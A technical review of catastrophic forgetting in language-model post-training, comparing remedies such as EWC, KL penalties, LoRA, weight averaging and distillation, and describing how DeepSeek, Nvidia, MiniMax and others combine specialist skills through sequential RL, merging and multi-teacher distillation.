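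In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss is ½ · (100x² + y²). If the new loss is ½ · ((x − 1)² + (y − 1)²), ordinary training ends at x = y = 1, where the old loss is 50.5. With EWC at λ = 1, training ends at about x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, where the old loss is 0.13 and the new loss has fallen from 1 to 0.62. A penalty that treated both weights alike would leave the new loss at 0.90 for the same old loss. EWC is better than weaker training in this example because it lets the model learn through the weight that matters less to the old task.

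EWC must store the old weights and one F_i for each, or 16 billion extra numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses an "online" version that combines the F_i values from all completed tasks into one running total, so storage does not grow as updates accumulate.

The estimate ignores interactions between weights and is reliable only near their old values. Watts and colleagues found that even the full curvature formula became less accurate as the fine-tuning learning rate rose, and that it usually overestimated the damage. Applying a curvature-based penalty only to LoRA's small set of weights reduces the computation needed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that this improved the balance of learning and forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B. The result is encouraging, but 8B is a modest model size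 for a method with such a long history.

### Penalties on the outputs

A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs and leaves the weights free to move. The two kinds of penalty are closely related. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the full Fisher matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix. The KL penalty includes the interactions between weights and still measures the change in outputs correctly when the weights have moved a long way.

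The old model has to process the same text as the new one, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* puts the computation at 1.5 times that of ordinary fine-tuning. Running the old model also normally requires a second copy in memory, but LoRA avoids this because switching off the adapter gives the old model.

As with InstructGPT, a KL penalty protects only the behaviour elicited by the text it is applied to. Marek and colleagues applied it to text resembling the old training data. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) instead applied a penalty to new-task data while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. A weak penalty did not prevent forgetting, and a strong one held back learning without preserving the old abilities.

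*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports more favourable results. At some settings, a KL penalty on new-task data greatly reduced forgetting in Qwen models without hindering learning. The paper recommends combining the penalty with replay of open web text. Its models learned to write short texts, such as headlines and simplified sentences, while Chavan and colleagues trained on long written reasoning. Keeping a model's outputs close to its old ones probably interferes less with learning to write short texts than with learning long reasoning.

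### Small adapters

LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W_new = W + B · A.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA's matrices B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. LoRA needs no old data, and removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, the product B · A can change every entry of the matrix, so training few weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found severe forgetting with adapters less than 0.5% the size of the model, even after short training on small datasets.

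In Thede and colleagues' tests on legal data, higher LoRA ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting, while lower ranks did the reverse. Raising the learning rate had the same effect as raising the rank. In these tests, LoRA preserved old abilities only by limiting how much the model learned, as training it less would.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tested that explanation by training with many learning rates. In every case, including tests on GPT-2, at least one fully fine-tuned checkpoint had both learned more and forgotten less than LoRA. An influential earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less, which the paper attributes to comparing the methods at only one learning rate each. LoRA still uses much less memory, which is reason enough for many developers to use it.

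The amount of forgetting also depends on the type of adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six types, and LoRA led to the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. PiSSA, which starts by training the strongest directions of each weight matrix, led to the most forgetting in every complete mathematics and coding comparison with matched settings.

### Protecting the strongest directions

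Chavan and colleagues do the opposite of PiSSA and freeze the strongest directions. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each pair. If U and V contain the strongest output and input directions, every update ΔW becomes

(I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. This removes any part of the update that would read from or write to a protected direction. The researchers protected the top 99%. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that leaves only 41 input and 41 output directions free. Recalculating the directions during training gives the model more room to learn, but weakens the protection.

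Ordinary SFT on scientific reasoning lowered the general benchmark scores of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters by 30 to 40 points. With the protected directions, models of 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about 1% of their original performance and learned the new task better than with ordinary SFT. The trend was the same in a shorter experiment with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

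A method that improves both learning and retention does more than weaken the same training. But ordinary SFT did unusually heavy damage in this experiment, and a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap. Across four subjects, only a version that recalculated the directions every ten steps matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new tasks, and it lost another 3 to 5 points of old ability.

### Averaging back towards the old model

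A developer who has the old and new weights can average them without any data or training. The only substantial work is testing several mixtures.

There is good reason to expect weight averaging to work if the old and new checkpoints are close. If each minimizes a quadratic loss for its own task, a model that moves a share α of the way from old to new has α² of the damage on the old task and 1 − (1 − α)² of the gain on the new one. Halfway, that is a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain. If the checkpoints are far apart, the quadratic approximation may fail between them, and the average may do badly on both tasks.

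*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case where averaging did even better than the formula. After a model was fine-tuned to recognise birds, averaging its weights equally with its predecessor's raised its score on a different set of birds from 71.6 to 82.3, and its score on the birds it had trained on from 91.1 to 91.5. This was a single run with one model. Lin and colleagues also reduced the alignment tax by averaging models from before and after RLHF.

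Weight averaging was less successful in tests on language models with heavier training. Harmon and colleagues averaged each of three 7-billion-parameter models with its starting checkpoint. Even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and severely damaged OpenThinker3. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still forgot some answers. They suggest that the checkpoints may have been too far apart, and note that successful merging work often combines eight or more models.

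Thede and colleagues tried weight averaging on models of 8 to 14 billion parameters after legal SFT. Giving the old model more weight preserved more of its abilities but reduced legal performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several more complex ways of combining the weights gave the same trade-off. Applying DPO after averaging recovered part of the legal performance.

That trade may still be worthwhile. SFT had raised the legal score by only 1.2% in the Qwen model and 1.5% in the Gemma model, but by 9.6% in Llama. A company could reasonably give up part of a 1.5% gain to preserve its model's other abilities, unless its own tests showed a larger gain than the public benchmark did.

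### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer can also accept some forgetting and then use the old model to reteach the lost behaviour. The AI company Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-8B on an assistant that had to know the company's internal documents. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports the results of two tests, one on the documents and one on following instructions.

| Version | Knowledge of documents | Following instructions |
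|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The chat data, a form of replay, paired prompts from a public collection with new answers written by the original Qwen3-8B. Those answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, another sign that replay works best with answers the model wrote itself. But no mixture fully preserved instruction following. Training with LoRA did not preserve it either, and the model learned less about the documents.

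The repair used distillation, in which the damaged model generated answers to the chat prompts and the original Qwen3-8B scored every token. Instruction following returned to within two points of its original level. Knowledge of the documents rose by five points, even though the distillation used no documents. Some of that knowledge had probably been in the weights already but was hard to retrieve.

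Training a model on answers it wrote earlier protects against forgetting less well than distillation does. It caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer the chat prompts and then trained the same model on those answers with SFT, and its instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate.

For example, suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3. When its sample contains A, SFT raises A's score in proportion to 0.3, and when it contains B, SFT lowers A's score in proportion to 0.7. These changes cancel on average, but a finite sample will contain slightly too many of one token, so the model moves. The stored answers then no longer match the model's current probabilities. Distillation makes no correction while student and teacher agree, and if the student drifts, the fixed teacher pulls it back. The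 KL penalty on self-written text works for the same reason.

Chavan and colleagues had less success with a KL-based repair on Qwen3-8B after training it on written reasoning. The repair recovered only part of the lost ability and reduced the gains from the new training. Thinking Machines repaired its model with chat and instruction prompts and then tested instruction following, so its result doesn't show whether a skill missing from the prompts, such as coding, would return.

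### Choices made before post-training

Developers who pretrain their own models can make them less fragile from the start. The method behind Watts and colleagues' flatter models, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights w whose loss stays low even after the worst small disturbance ε:

min over w of [max over |ε| ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)].

At each step, sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Using the method only in the last tenth of pretraining, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit for about 10% more computation.

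They tested such a late phase on OLMo 2 1B with 50 billion tokens. The base model scored slightly lower than the standard one, 42.9 against 43.2. Besides the 31% reduction in forgetting after mathematics training, it forgot 22% less than the standard model with a second mathematics dataset and 35% less with general instructions, but no less with music, when both were fine-tuned to the same loss on the new data. It also lost 40% less performance when compressed to four bits per weight.

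In smaller models, pretraining with a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay also reduced later forgetting, without doubling the compute per step. Both could make the base model slightly worse, so a developer choosing settings only by pretraining loss would reject them.

A developer who knows in advance what the model will specialise in can also add data from that field to pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that this helped at every amount of replayed general data it tested in later training. Companies that adapt someone else's finished model cannot make any of these choices.

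### The remedies compared

The sizes below are the largest in the tests described here.

| Method | Largest model | Effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of self-written answers | 235B (Zhu and colleagues) | Little average loss, but no comparison without replay | Old model and varied prompts |
| Protecting the strongest directions | 32B (Chavan and colleagues) | Much less forgetting with equal or better learning | Decomposition of each weight matrix |
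| LoRA | 14B (Thede and colleagues) | Less forgetting, but less learning | Frozen old weights |
| Averaging with the predecessor | 14B (Thede and colleagues) | Less forgetting, but less learning; made two of three 7B models worse (Harmon and colleagues) | Old weights |
| Distillation from the predecessor | 8B (Thinking Machines) | Instruction following rose from 79% to 83%, against 85% originally | Old model and prompts for the lost skill |
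| KL penalty on new-task data | 8B (Chavan and colleagues) | No reliable improvement | Old model during training |
| Curvature penalty on LoRA weights | 8B (*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*) | Better balance of learning and forgetting | Old weights and sample data for the old skills |
| KL penalty on old or self-written text | 1B (Marek and colleagues) | Almost no forgetting on three knowledge tests | Old model and suitable text |
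| Sharpness-aware pretraining | 1B (Watts and colleagues) | 22% to 35% less forgetting on three of four datasets | Control of late pretraining |

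## How do developers of the largest models train many skills into one?

Researchers have tested most remedies for forgetting on models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, usually while teaching one new skill. Developers of much larger models want a single model that can do mathematics, write software, search the web, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. Training for any one of these skills can interfere with the others. Some developers train all the skills together in one RL run, some train them in sequence, and some train a specialist model for each skill and then combine them.

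### All domains in one run

The Chinese company MiniMax mixes the domains when training its M2 models, which have about 230 billion parameters and use about 10 billion for each token. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) says that RL only on agent tasks, which are long jobs where the model uses software tools over many steps, "risks catastrophic forgetting" of reasoning and general knowledge. The paper also says that when the domains are trained in sequence, "gains in one domain erode performance in previously trained domains".

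MiniMax therefore trains on reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in every stage of RL. Early stages contain more reasoning and general requests, and later ones contain more coding and agent tasks. The problems also get harder over time, and the model is allowed longer answers. Because no domain is ever dropped, this amounts to sequential training with replay, in which the model writes new answers to old kinds of prompt.

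Mixing tasks is hard in practice because a simple attempt takes seconds and an agent task can take hours. If the training program always used whichever attempts finished first, early batches would contain mostly short, easy tasks, and the hard ones would pile up later. The tasks would no longer be well mixed, which MiniMax says makes training unstable. MiniMax therefore puts the attempts in a queue and lets the program take finished ones in any order, but only from a window covering about the first 30% of the queue. The window moves forward only as the program uses the attempts at its front.

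### One domain after another

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from the kind of sequence that MiniMax warns against. The Nvidia team started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they applied RL in five stages: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming, and repairing real software. They separated the domains partly for speed. Checking a mathematical answer takes far less time than running and testing code, so a stage with only mathematics never has to wait for slow checks. Separate stages also let them use different training settings for each domain.

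They found that later stages "rarely degrade the benchmark performance attained in earlier domains", and they give four reasons why RL resists forgetting:

- The model writes its own training answers, so it keeps practising old behaviour wherever that behaviour still earns a reward.
- RL improves results without demanding exact wording, so knowledge that still helps to earn rewards tends to persist.
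- The rewards of different domains mostly agree, since all of them favour accurate answers without padding. Forgetting can still occur when similar prompts get opposing rewards, for example for brevity in one stage and for detailed steps in another.
- The team kept the prompts of different stages apart and moved from general to specialised skills, so that general habits would not overwrite specialised ones.

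The first two reasons concern RL itself and fit the earlier evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs. But they are incomplete, because in the programming stage the model is trained only on programming prompts, so it practises mathematics only as far as programming requires it.

The other two reasons depend on how a developer designs the sequence, which seems to matter. In early experiments, the team left mathematics prompts in the human-preference stage, and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%. A reward model trained on human preferences is less reliable for grading mathematics than a program that checks the answer.

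The five stages together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 72.8 to 80.1 on AIME 2025, from 56.7 to 71.1 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and from 26.1 to 37.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 83.0 to 83.7. Both models improved on every test for which the paper gives a pre-RL score. A later stage could still have reversed part of an earlier stage's gain, and the word "rarely" suggests that this sometimes happened. The runs used no KL penalty, so that can't explain why the models kept so much of their earlier ability.

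Some training stages also improved skills they did not target. The final version of the human-preference stage contained no mathematics or programming prompts, yet it improved performance in both. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive answers, which let the model finish more of its reasoning within the length limit.

Sequential training seems riskier when the stages use ordinary next-token prediction. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model, Super, that could already read a million tokens of text. Nvidia then trained it on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering material, in pieces of at most 256,000 tokens. Afterwards it scored only 33.5 on a test of million-token inputs. Training on another 9 billion tokens of long material, about a seventh as many, brought the score back to 81.0.

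Nvidia avoided such a loss when it taught the same model Indian languages. Only 10 billion of the 100 billion tokens in that stage were Indian-language text, and the rest repeated the previous training mixture. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 points, and Nvidia found no regressions on a broad set of English tests. Most studies of this method, replay, use much smaller models. Without a run that omits the old data, we can't tell how much of it the model needed.

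### Why the accounts conflict

MiniMax objects to sequential RL, while Wang and colleagues support it. Wang and colleagues have better evidence, because they publish scores measured after each stage and MiniMax gives no figures. But their models are far smaller than MiniMax's, and they did not train them on the kind of long agent tasks that MiniMax cares about most.

Both could be right if the outcome depends on whether the rewards conflict. MiniMax gives its models an extra reward for finishing agent tasks quickly, and training for speed may make a model reason less carefully on other tasks. Nemotron-Cascade's later stages give rewards almost entirely for correct results. This explanation is only a guess, because MiniMax doesn't describe the losses it saw.

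Developers also disagree about mixed RL. MiniMax credits it with improving every domain, while DeepSeek associates it with worse performance. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops language models, moved away from it, citing "the instability of traditional mixed-domain RL training" in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025). Nvidia used mixed RL for its largest model and found broad improvement, but each added domain left less room in a batch for the others. These developers also differ in their models, tasks and training software, so their experience doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

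### Specialists trained apart

Meituan, DeepSeek, Nvidia and, for Solar Open 2, the Korean company Upstage now train separate specialist models and then combine them. They train each specialist with the data, rewards and settings that suit its domain. Teams can work in parallel, and a failed run in one domain does not harm the others. Interference still occurs, but it moves to the step where the developer combines the specialists.

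*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest of these models, with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek used a mixed RL stage for its previous model but has now "entirely replaced" it with distillation from more than ten specialists. It trains each specialist from the base model, first with SFT on data from the specialist's domain, then with RL using rewards for that domain.

DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. The finished model has three modes, from a quick answer to very long deliberation, and the specialists for each mode had their own length limits and penalties. Rewarding the same model for both brevity and thoroughness would create the sort of conflict that Wang and colleagues expect to cause forgetting. Training the modes separately avoids that conflict, and the format of the request later determines which mode the combined model uses.

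A developer can also keep the specialists separate. According to Wang and colleagues, Alibaba first released Qwen3 as a single model with a reasoning mode and a quick mode, then went back to separate models, and the separate reasoning models did significantly better. The researchers doubt that separate models are necessary. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning data alone and another on the same data plus quick answers. After SFT, the two scored about equally on most tests, but the combined model scored four points lower on SWE-bench Verified. They report that RL on an equal split of both modes closed the gap.

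### Adding up the weights

The cheapest way to combine specialists is merging. The usual recipe, task arithmetic, takes the change in weights that each specialist made to a shared starting checkpoint and adds a share of every change back to it:

w = w_start + a · Σ (w_i − w_start),

summed over the specialists. A plain average of ten specialists corresponds to a = 0.1. By the rough formula for averaging two checkpoints, moving a tenth of the way towards a specialist brings 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of its gain, even if the other nine changes do no harm. A larger a brings more of each gain, but it also adds together changes that conflict. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, both changes vanish.

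Meituan used this general approach for LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with 560 billion parameters. It trained one specialist for science and mathematics, one for coding and one for agent tasks, merged them, and finished with a general RL stage for robustness, safety and human preferences. Meituan calls the merged model nearly Pareto-optimal, meaning that hardly any skill could improve without another getting worse. Such a model can still perform well below its specialists in some domains.

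DeepSeek chose distillation to avoid "the performance degradation often encountered in traditional weight-merging or mixed RL techniques". Its specialists may have been hard to merge because each had been through its own SFT and RL, and their weights had probably diverged considerably. Distillation uses the models' outputs, so the specialists' weights do not need to be compatible.

### How Nemotron 3 Ultra combines its teachers

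Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The model it describes has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token.

Nvidia first prepared the student with SFT, then one RL run that mixed about fifteen kinds of task. Each batch held 8,192 answers, 16 for each of 512 prompts, so an equal split would have given each kind of task about 34 prompts. Nvidia says it went beyond this run because including more domains in a run meant "diluting the per-domain learning signal".

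Nvidia then trained more than ten specialists as teachers. The software specialist learned to fix code, and hidden tests checked its fixes. Nvidia deleted each project's later history so that the model couldn't look up the actual fix. A safety specialist practised ignoring malicious instructions hidden in documents it read for a user. A factuality specialist earned rewards for declining to answer when it was unsure. Some specialists started from the student, while others started from an earlier checkpoint and had their own SFT data.

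The differences in SFT data caused trouble because a teacher can judge an answer well only if it resembles answers from its own training, and specialists trained on different data reasoned differently from the student. Nvidia therefore gave the student a brief warm-up of SFT on the teachers' training data. It reports that this did little damage to unrelated domains and that the next step repaired the damage.

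In the distillation step, the student writes one answer y to each of 1,024 prompts, and the teacher for that prompt's domain scores it token by token. Training maximises

J = Σ_i λ_i · E[ Σ_t (ln teacher_i(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln student(y_t | x, y_<t)) ],

where i runs over the domains, x is a prompt from domain i, and λ_i sets how much that domain counts. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first token then scores ln(0.9/0.5), or +0.59, and the second ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The average score is −0.51, which is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher.

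The mathematics teacher may have become poor at conversation, but the student doesn't pick up this weakness because that teacher is never given the chat prompts. The student has to infer from the prompt which kind of behaviour to use.

To save time, the student writes new answers while the teachers are still scoring earlier ones and the training program is updating the weights. Some answers come from a slightly older version of the student, so the program compensates by adjusting how much they count in the update. For most agent tasks, the student writes only a single step. In the office tasks, a stronger model had supplied the earlier steps. Writing single steps avoids waiting for whole tasks to finish, but it makes the training less than fully on-policy.

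Nvidia ran the cycle twice. The first round produced a better student, and Nvidia trained further specialists from it. The second round combined these with the specialists from the first. The table gives the student's scores before and after each round. The last column shows what share of the gap between the original student and the specialist the final model closed.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Specialist | Gap closed |
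|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Office work (GDPval) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Avoiding invented answers (OmniScience) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 72% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
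| Olympiad mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The final model beat the original student on all of these tests, so the skills did not cancel each other out when it learned from many teachers at once. It even beat the specialist on command-line tasks. Much of that advantage was in data-science tasks, where Nvidia suspects the model applied skills from the office specialist.

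The table is weaker evidence about forgetting. Nvidia had a specialist for each skill in it, so the scores don't measure abilities that no specialist taught. The final model also had more training than the student it is compared with, even without counting the specialists' training, so a longer mixed RL run with the same total computation might have closed some of the gap.

### What the student cannot learn this way

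The final model gained only 1.1 of a possible 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Nvidia's explanation is that the specialist had gained its advantage by training on a large collection of solutions, written by DeepSeek's V4 model, that the student had never seen. MOPD scores what the student writes, so it teaches little about a line of reasoning the student almost never tries.

The mathematics shows how strong this limit is. If the student gives a token probability p and the teacher gives it q, the average push on that token's score is

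p · [ln(q/p) + KL(student‖teacher)].

Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5. If the student gives the first token 0.1, the push towards it is about 0.20. If the student gives it only 0.001, the push is about 0.007, nearly 30 times weaker, although the student is now much further from the teacher.

SFT does not have this problem because it shows the student the missing steps directly, which may be why the warm-up helped. The final score on office work was 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without it, and on web research it was 44.4 and 33.0. On Humanity's Last Exam the scores were almost the same, 26.7 and 26.3, so a brief warm-up could not replace the specialist's much larger training. Nvidia credits the improvement to better guidance from the teachers during distillation. But the warm-up also taught the student those tasks directly, and the comparison can't separate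 the two effects because it has no score from after the warm-up alone.

DeepSeek and Nvidia differ in how many of the teacher's probabilities they use. Nvidia compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to only the token the student generated. DeepSeek compares them for every token in the vocabulary, because it found that the single-token estimate makes training noisy and often unstable. This takes a lot of engineering, since the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and the teachers can have trillions of parameters. DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed.

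Nvidia tried matching more of the teacher's probabilities, but saw no benefit and did worse on some agent tasks. It suspects that the teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable when the student has written something the teacher would never write, so the student ends up copying noise. Nvidia calls these experiments preliminary. The reverse divergence pushes the student in the same direction on average whether or not it is computed over the whole vocabulary. Using the whole vocabulary therefore reduces random variation in training, but should not help with steps the student hardly ever tries.

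### Protecting skills that have no teacher

The ten specialists don't cover every ability. For the remaining areas, Nvidia used a copy of the student from after the mixed RL run as another teacher. Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B in a similar way to repair drift after new training, while Nvidia's method corrects any drift during it.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the share of prompts that went to this "self-anchor". In the first of Super's two distillation stages, Nvidia sent 35% of prompts to an agent specialist, 25% to a reasoning specialist, 20% to one trained on human preferences, 15% to one that uses tools on images, and 5% to the self-anchor. The stage had only 30 updates of 512 prompts each, so the self-anchor handled fewer than 800 prompts. The specialists had branched off from the checkpoint that became the student, which should reduce the mismatch that Nemotron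 3 Ultra's warm-up had to correct.

Nvidia needed two stages because some scores peaked within a few updates and then declined. The first stage focused on skills that improve quickly and later regress, mainly agent tasks and reasoning. For the second stage, Nvidia dropped the two specialists for those skills and sent their prompts to the self-anchor. The self-anchor was now a copy of the model from the end of the first stage, and it handled 10% of the prompts. The remaining specialists covered human preferences and images, where progress was slower. MOPD can thus cause regressions itself, and the best time to stop differs between skills.

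Nvidia also made the second stage gentler by replacing each teacher with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% current student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the original method scores it ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. The blend gives the token 0.41, so the score is ln(0.41/0.5), or about −0.2. No token can score below ln(0.8), or −0.22, however low the teacher's probability is. The blend shrinks scores less for tokens that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does. With the two probabilities reversed, the score falls only from 2.3 to 1.0.

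The final scores suggest that having the right specialists matters a lot. Super is much smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra but beat it on Humanity's Last Exam, by 31.8 to 29.2, and on Nvidia's own chat test, by 52.7 to 34.3. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Super lost by 70.9 to 82.9. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a specialist for following instructions, while none of Super's named specialists covered it. The models also differ in size and data, and Super may never have had the skill, so its lower score does not show that distillation damaged its ability to follow instructions.

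### A controlled comparison

Reports on finished products rarely compare the strategies under equal conditions. *Open-MOPD* did so with a 3-billion-parameter model, measuring the average score across domains for five ways of combining those domains.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT on all domains together | 25.67 |
| Plain MOPD | 28.05 |
| RL on all domains together | 28.96 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 30.46 |
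| Corrected MOPD | 31.24 |

Plain MOPD performed worse than mixed RL and merging, the two methods that DeepSeek says it avoids. *Open-MOPD* traced this to answer length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the prompts but supplied only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the gradient. By those figures, an average prompt from the other domains supplied about 25 times as many tokens as an average instruction-following prompt.

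The MOPD objective sums scores over tokens, so unless something corrects for length, a domain's influence is roughly its number of prompts multiplied by the average length of its answers. Instruction following can get a fifth of the prompts but only a hundredth of the training, because the long answers in other domains determine nearly every update. Correcting the imbalance raised the average by more than three points and put MOPD ahead of merging, though only by 0.78.

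Developers can counter this by adjusting the weights λ_i in Nvidia's objective, or the similar ones in DeepSeek's. Nemotron 3 Ultra closed 72% of the gap to its specialist on IFBench, so instruction following evidently got enough training. The model's answers may also differ less in length, because a reasoning model can think at length even about a simple instruction.

The *Open-MOPD* result does not settle the question for large models. Its 3-billion-parameter model has less room for many skills, and its specialists had probably changed less from their common starting point than DeepSeek's had, which would favour merging. But the result does show that a badly balanced version of MOPD can do worse than simpler methods, and that an average score alone would not have revealed the cause.

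### How much of this is necessary?

MiniMax trains competitive models without specialists or distillation. It reports that M2.7, its latest checkpoint, solves 56.2% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Nvidia measured 49.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than twice as many parameters. These scores show that a developer can train a strong agent without MOPD, but not that mixing is better, because the two companies used different testing tools and the models differ in far more than their RL. Nvidia also skipped MOPD for Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model that it released alongside Super and post-trained with only SFT and RL.

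Developers usually explain their choice of strategy with a sentence or two about what went wrong before, and few publish the experiments behind it. DeepSeek gives no scores for the mixed RL stage it replaced when it explains the change, and MiniMax gives none for the sequential training it rejects. Nvidia has published more than most, including the warm-up comparison, its specialists' scores and several ideas that failed. It also lists untested alternatives, such as giving all specialists and the student the same SFT, or using the specialists to write SFT data for the student before distillation.

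Even less is known publicly about the strongest models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish little about how they combine skills. One of the few clues is GPT-5, which is now several model generations old. Wang and colleagues recount that OpenAI released it in 2025 as two models, one that answers quickly and one that reasons at length, with a router that chose between them. OpenAI said at the time that it still aimed to put both into a single model.

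## Does the damage build up over repeated updates?

In experiments that train one model through four or five rounds, old skills are weaker at the end, but they don't decline steadily. One round can cause most of the loss, and the next can partly restore the lost skill without any training on it.

### Four stages in a row

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on four kinds of task in turn: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, using up to fifteen tools to serve an online shop's customers, and following precise instructions. Every stage used RL, but the search and shop stages began with SFT because the base model could not call tools. The table gives one test for each skill.

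| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Mathematics training raised the search score by almost nine points before the model had any search training, and search training then lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points. The shop stage erased nearly everything the first two stages had gained. The last stage included no search tasks, yet the search score recovered 19 of the 31 points it had just lost. The mathematics score recovered 4 of its 17. A skill that returns without practice was still in the weights, so much of the search loss was probably a change in the model's default behavior.

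To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which training on each task moved the weights. The changes from the separate RL stages were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.004. They conclude that each task moves the model in a different direction, so a model trained on all of them in turn cannot reach the solution it would have reached by training on any one task alone.

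That does not explain the pattern in the table. Unrelated changes to billions of weights are usually close to perpendicular, and to a first approximation perpendicular changes do not interfere. The weight changes from the different stages were also about equally perpendicular to one another, yet search training left mathematical ability intact while shop training ruined it.

Another of their measurements points to SFT. They took solutions written by the mathematics checkpoint and counted how often each later checkpoint ranked the same next token first. On competition problems, the mathematics checkpoint was fairly confident in its top token at 95% of positions, and the later checkpoints matched it there more than 99% of the time. At the other 5%, the match rate fell to 73.8% after the search stage's SFT phase and 67.2% after the shop stage's SFT phase. The RL phases that followed hardly changed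 either figure.

The shop checkpoint's mathematics score had fallen by three quarters, but it still agreed with about 98% of all the tokens. When given the older model's reasoning, it mostly continues in the same way, so it may have lost the tendency to reason like that more than the ability.

### Repairing the four-stage model

Wang and colleagues then tried to recover the lost skills. The table compares the results with four specialist models, each trained from the base model on one task.

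| Version | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| End of the sequence | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Distilled from the four stage checkpoints | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four stage checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Shared model with four adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

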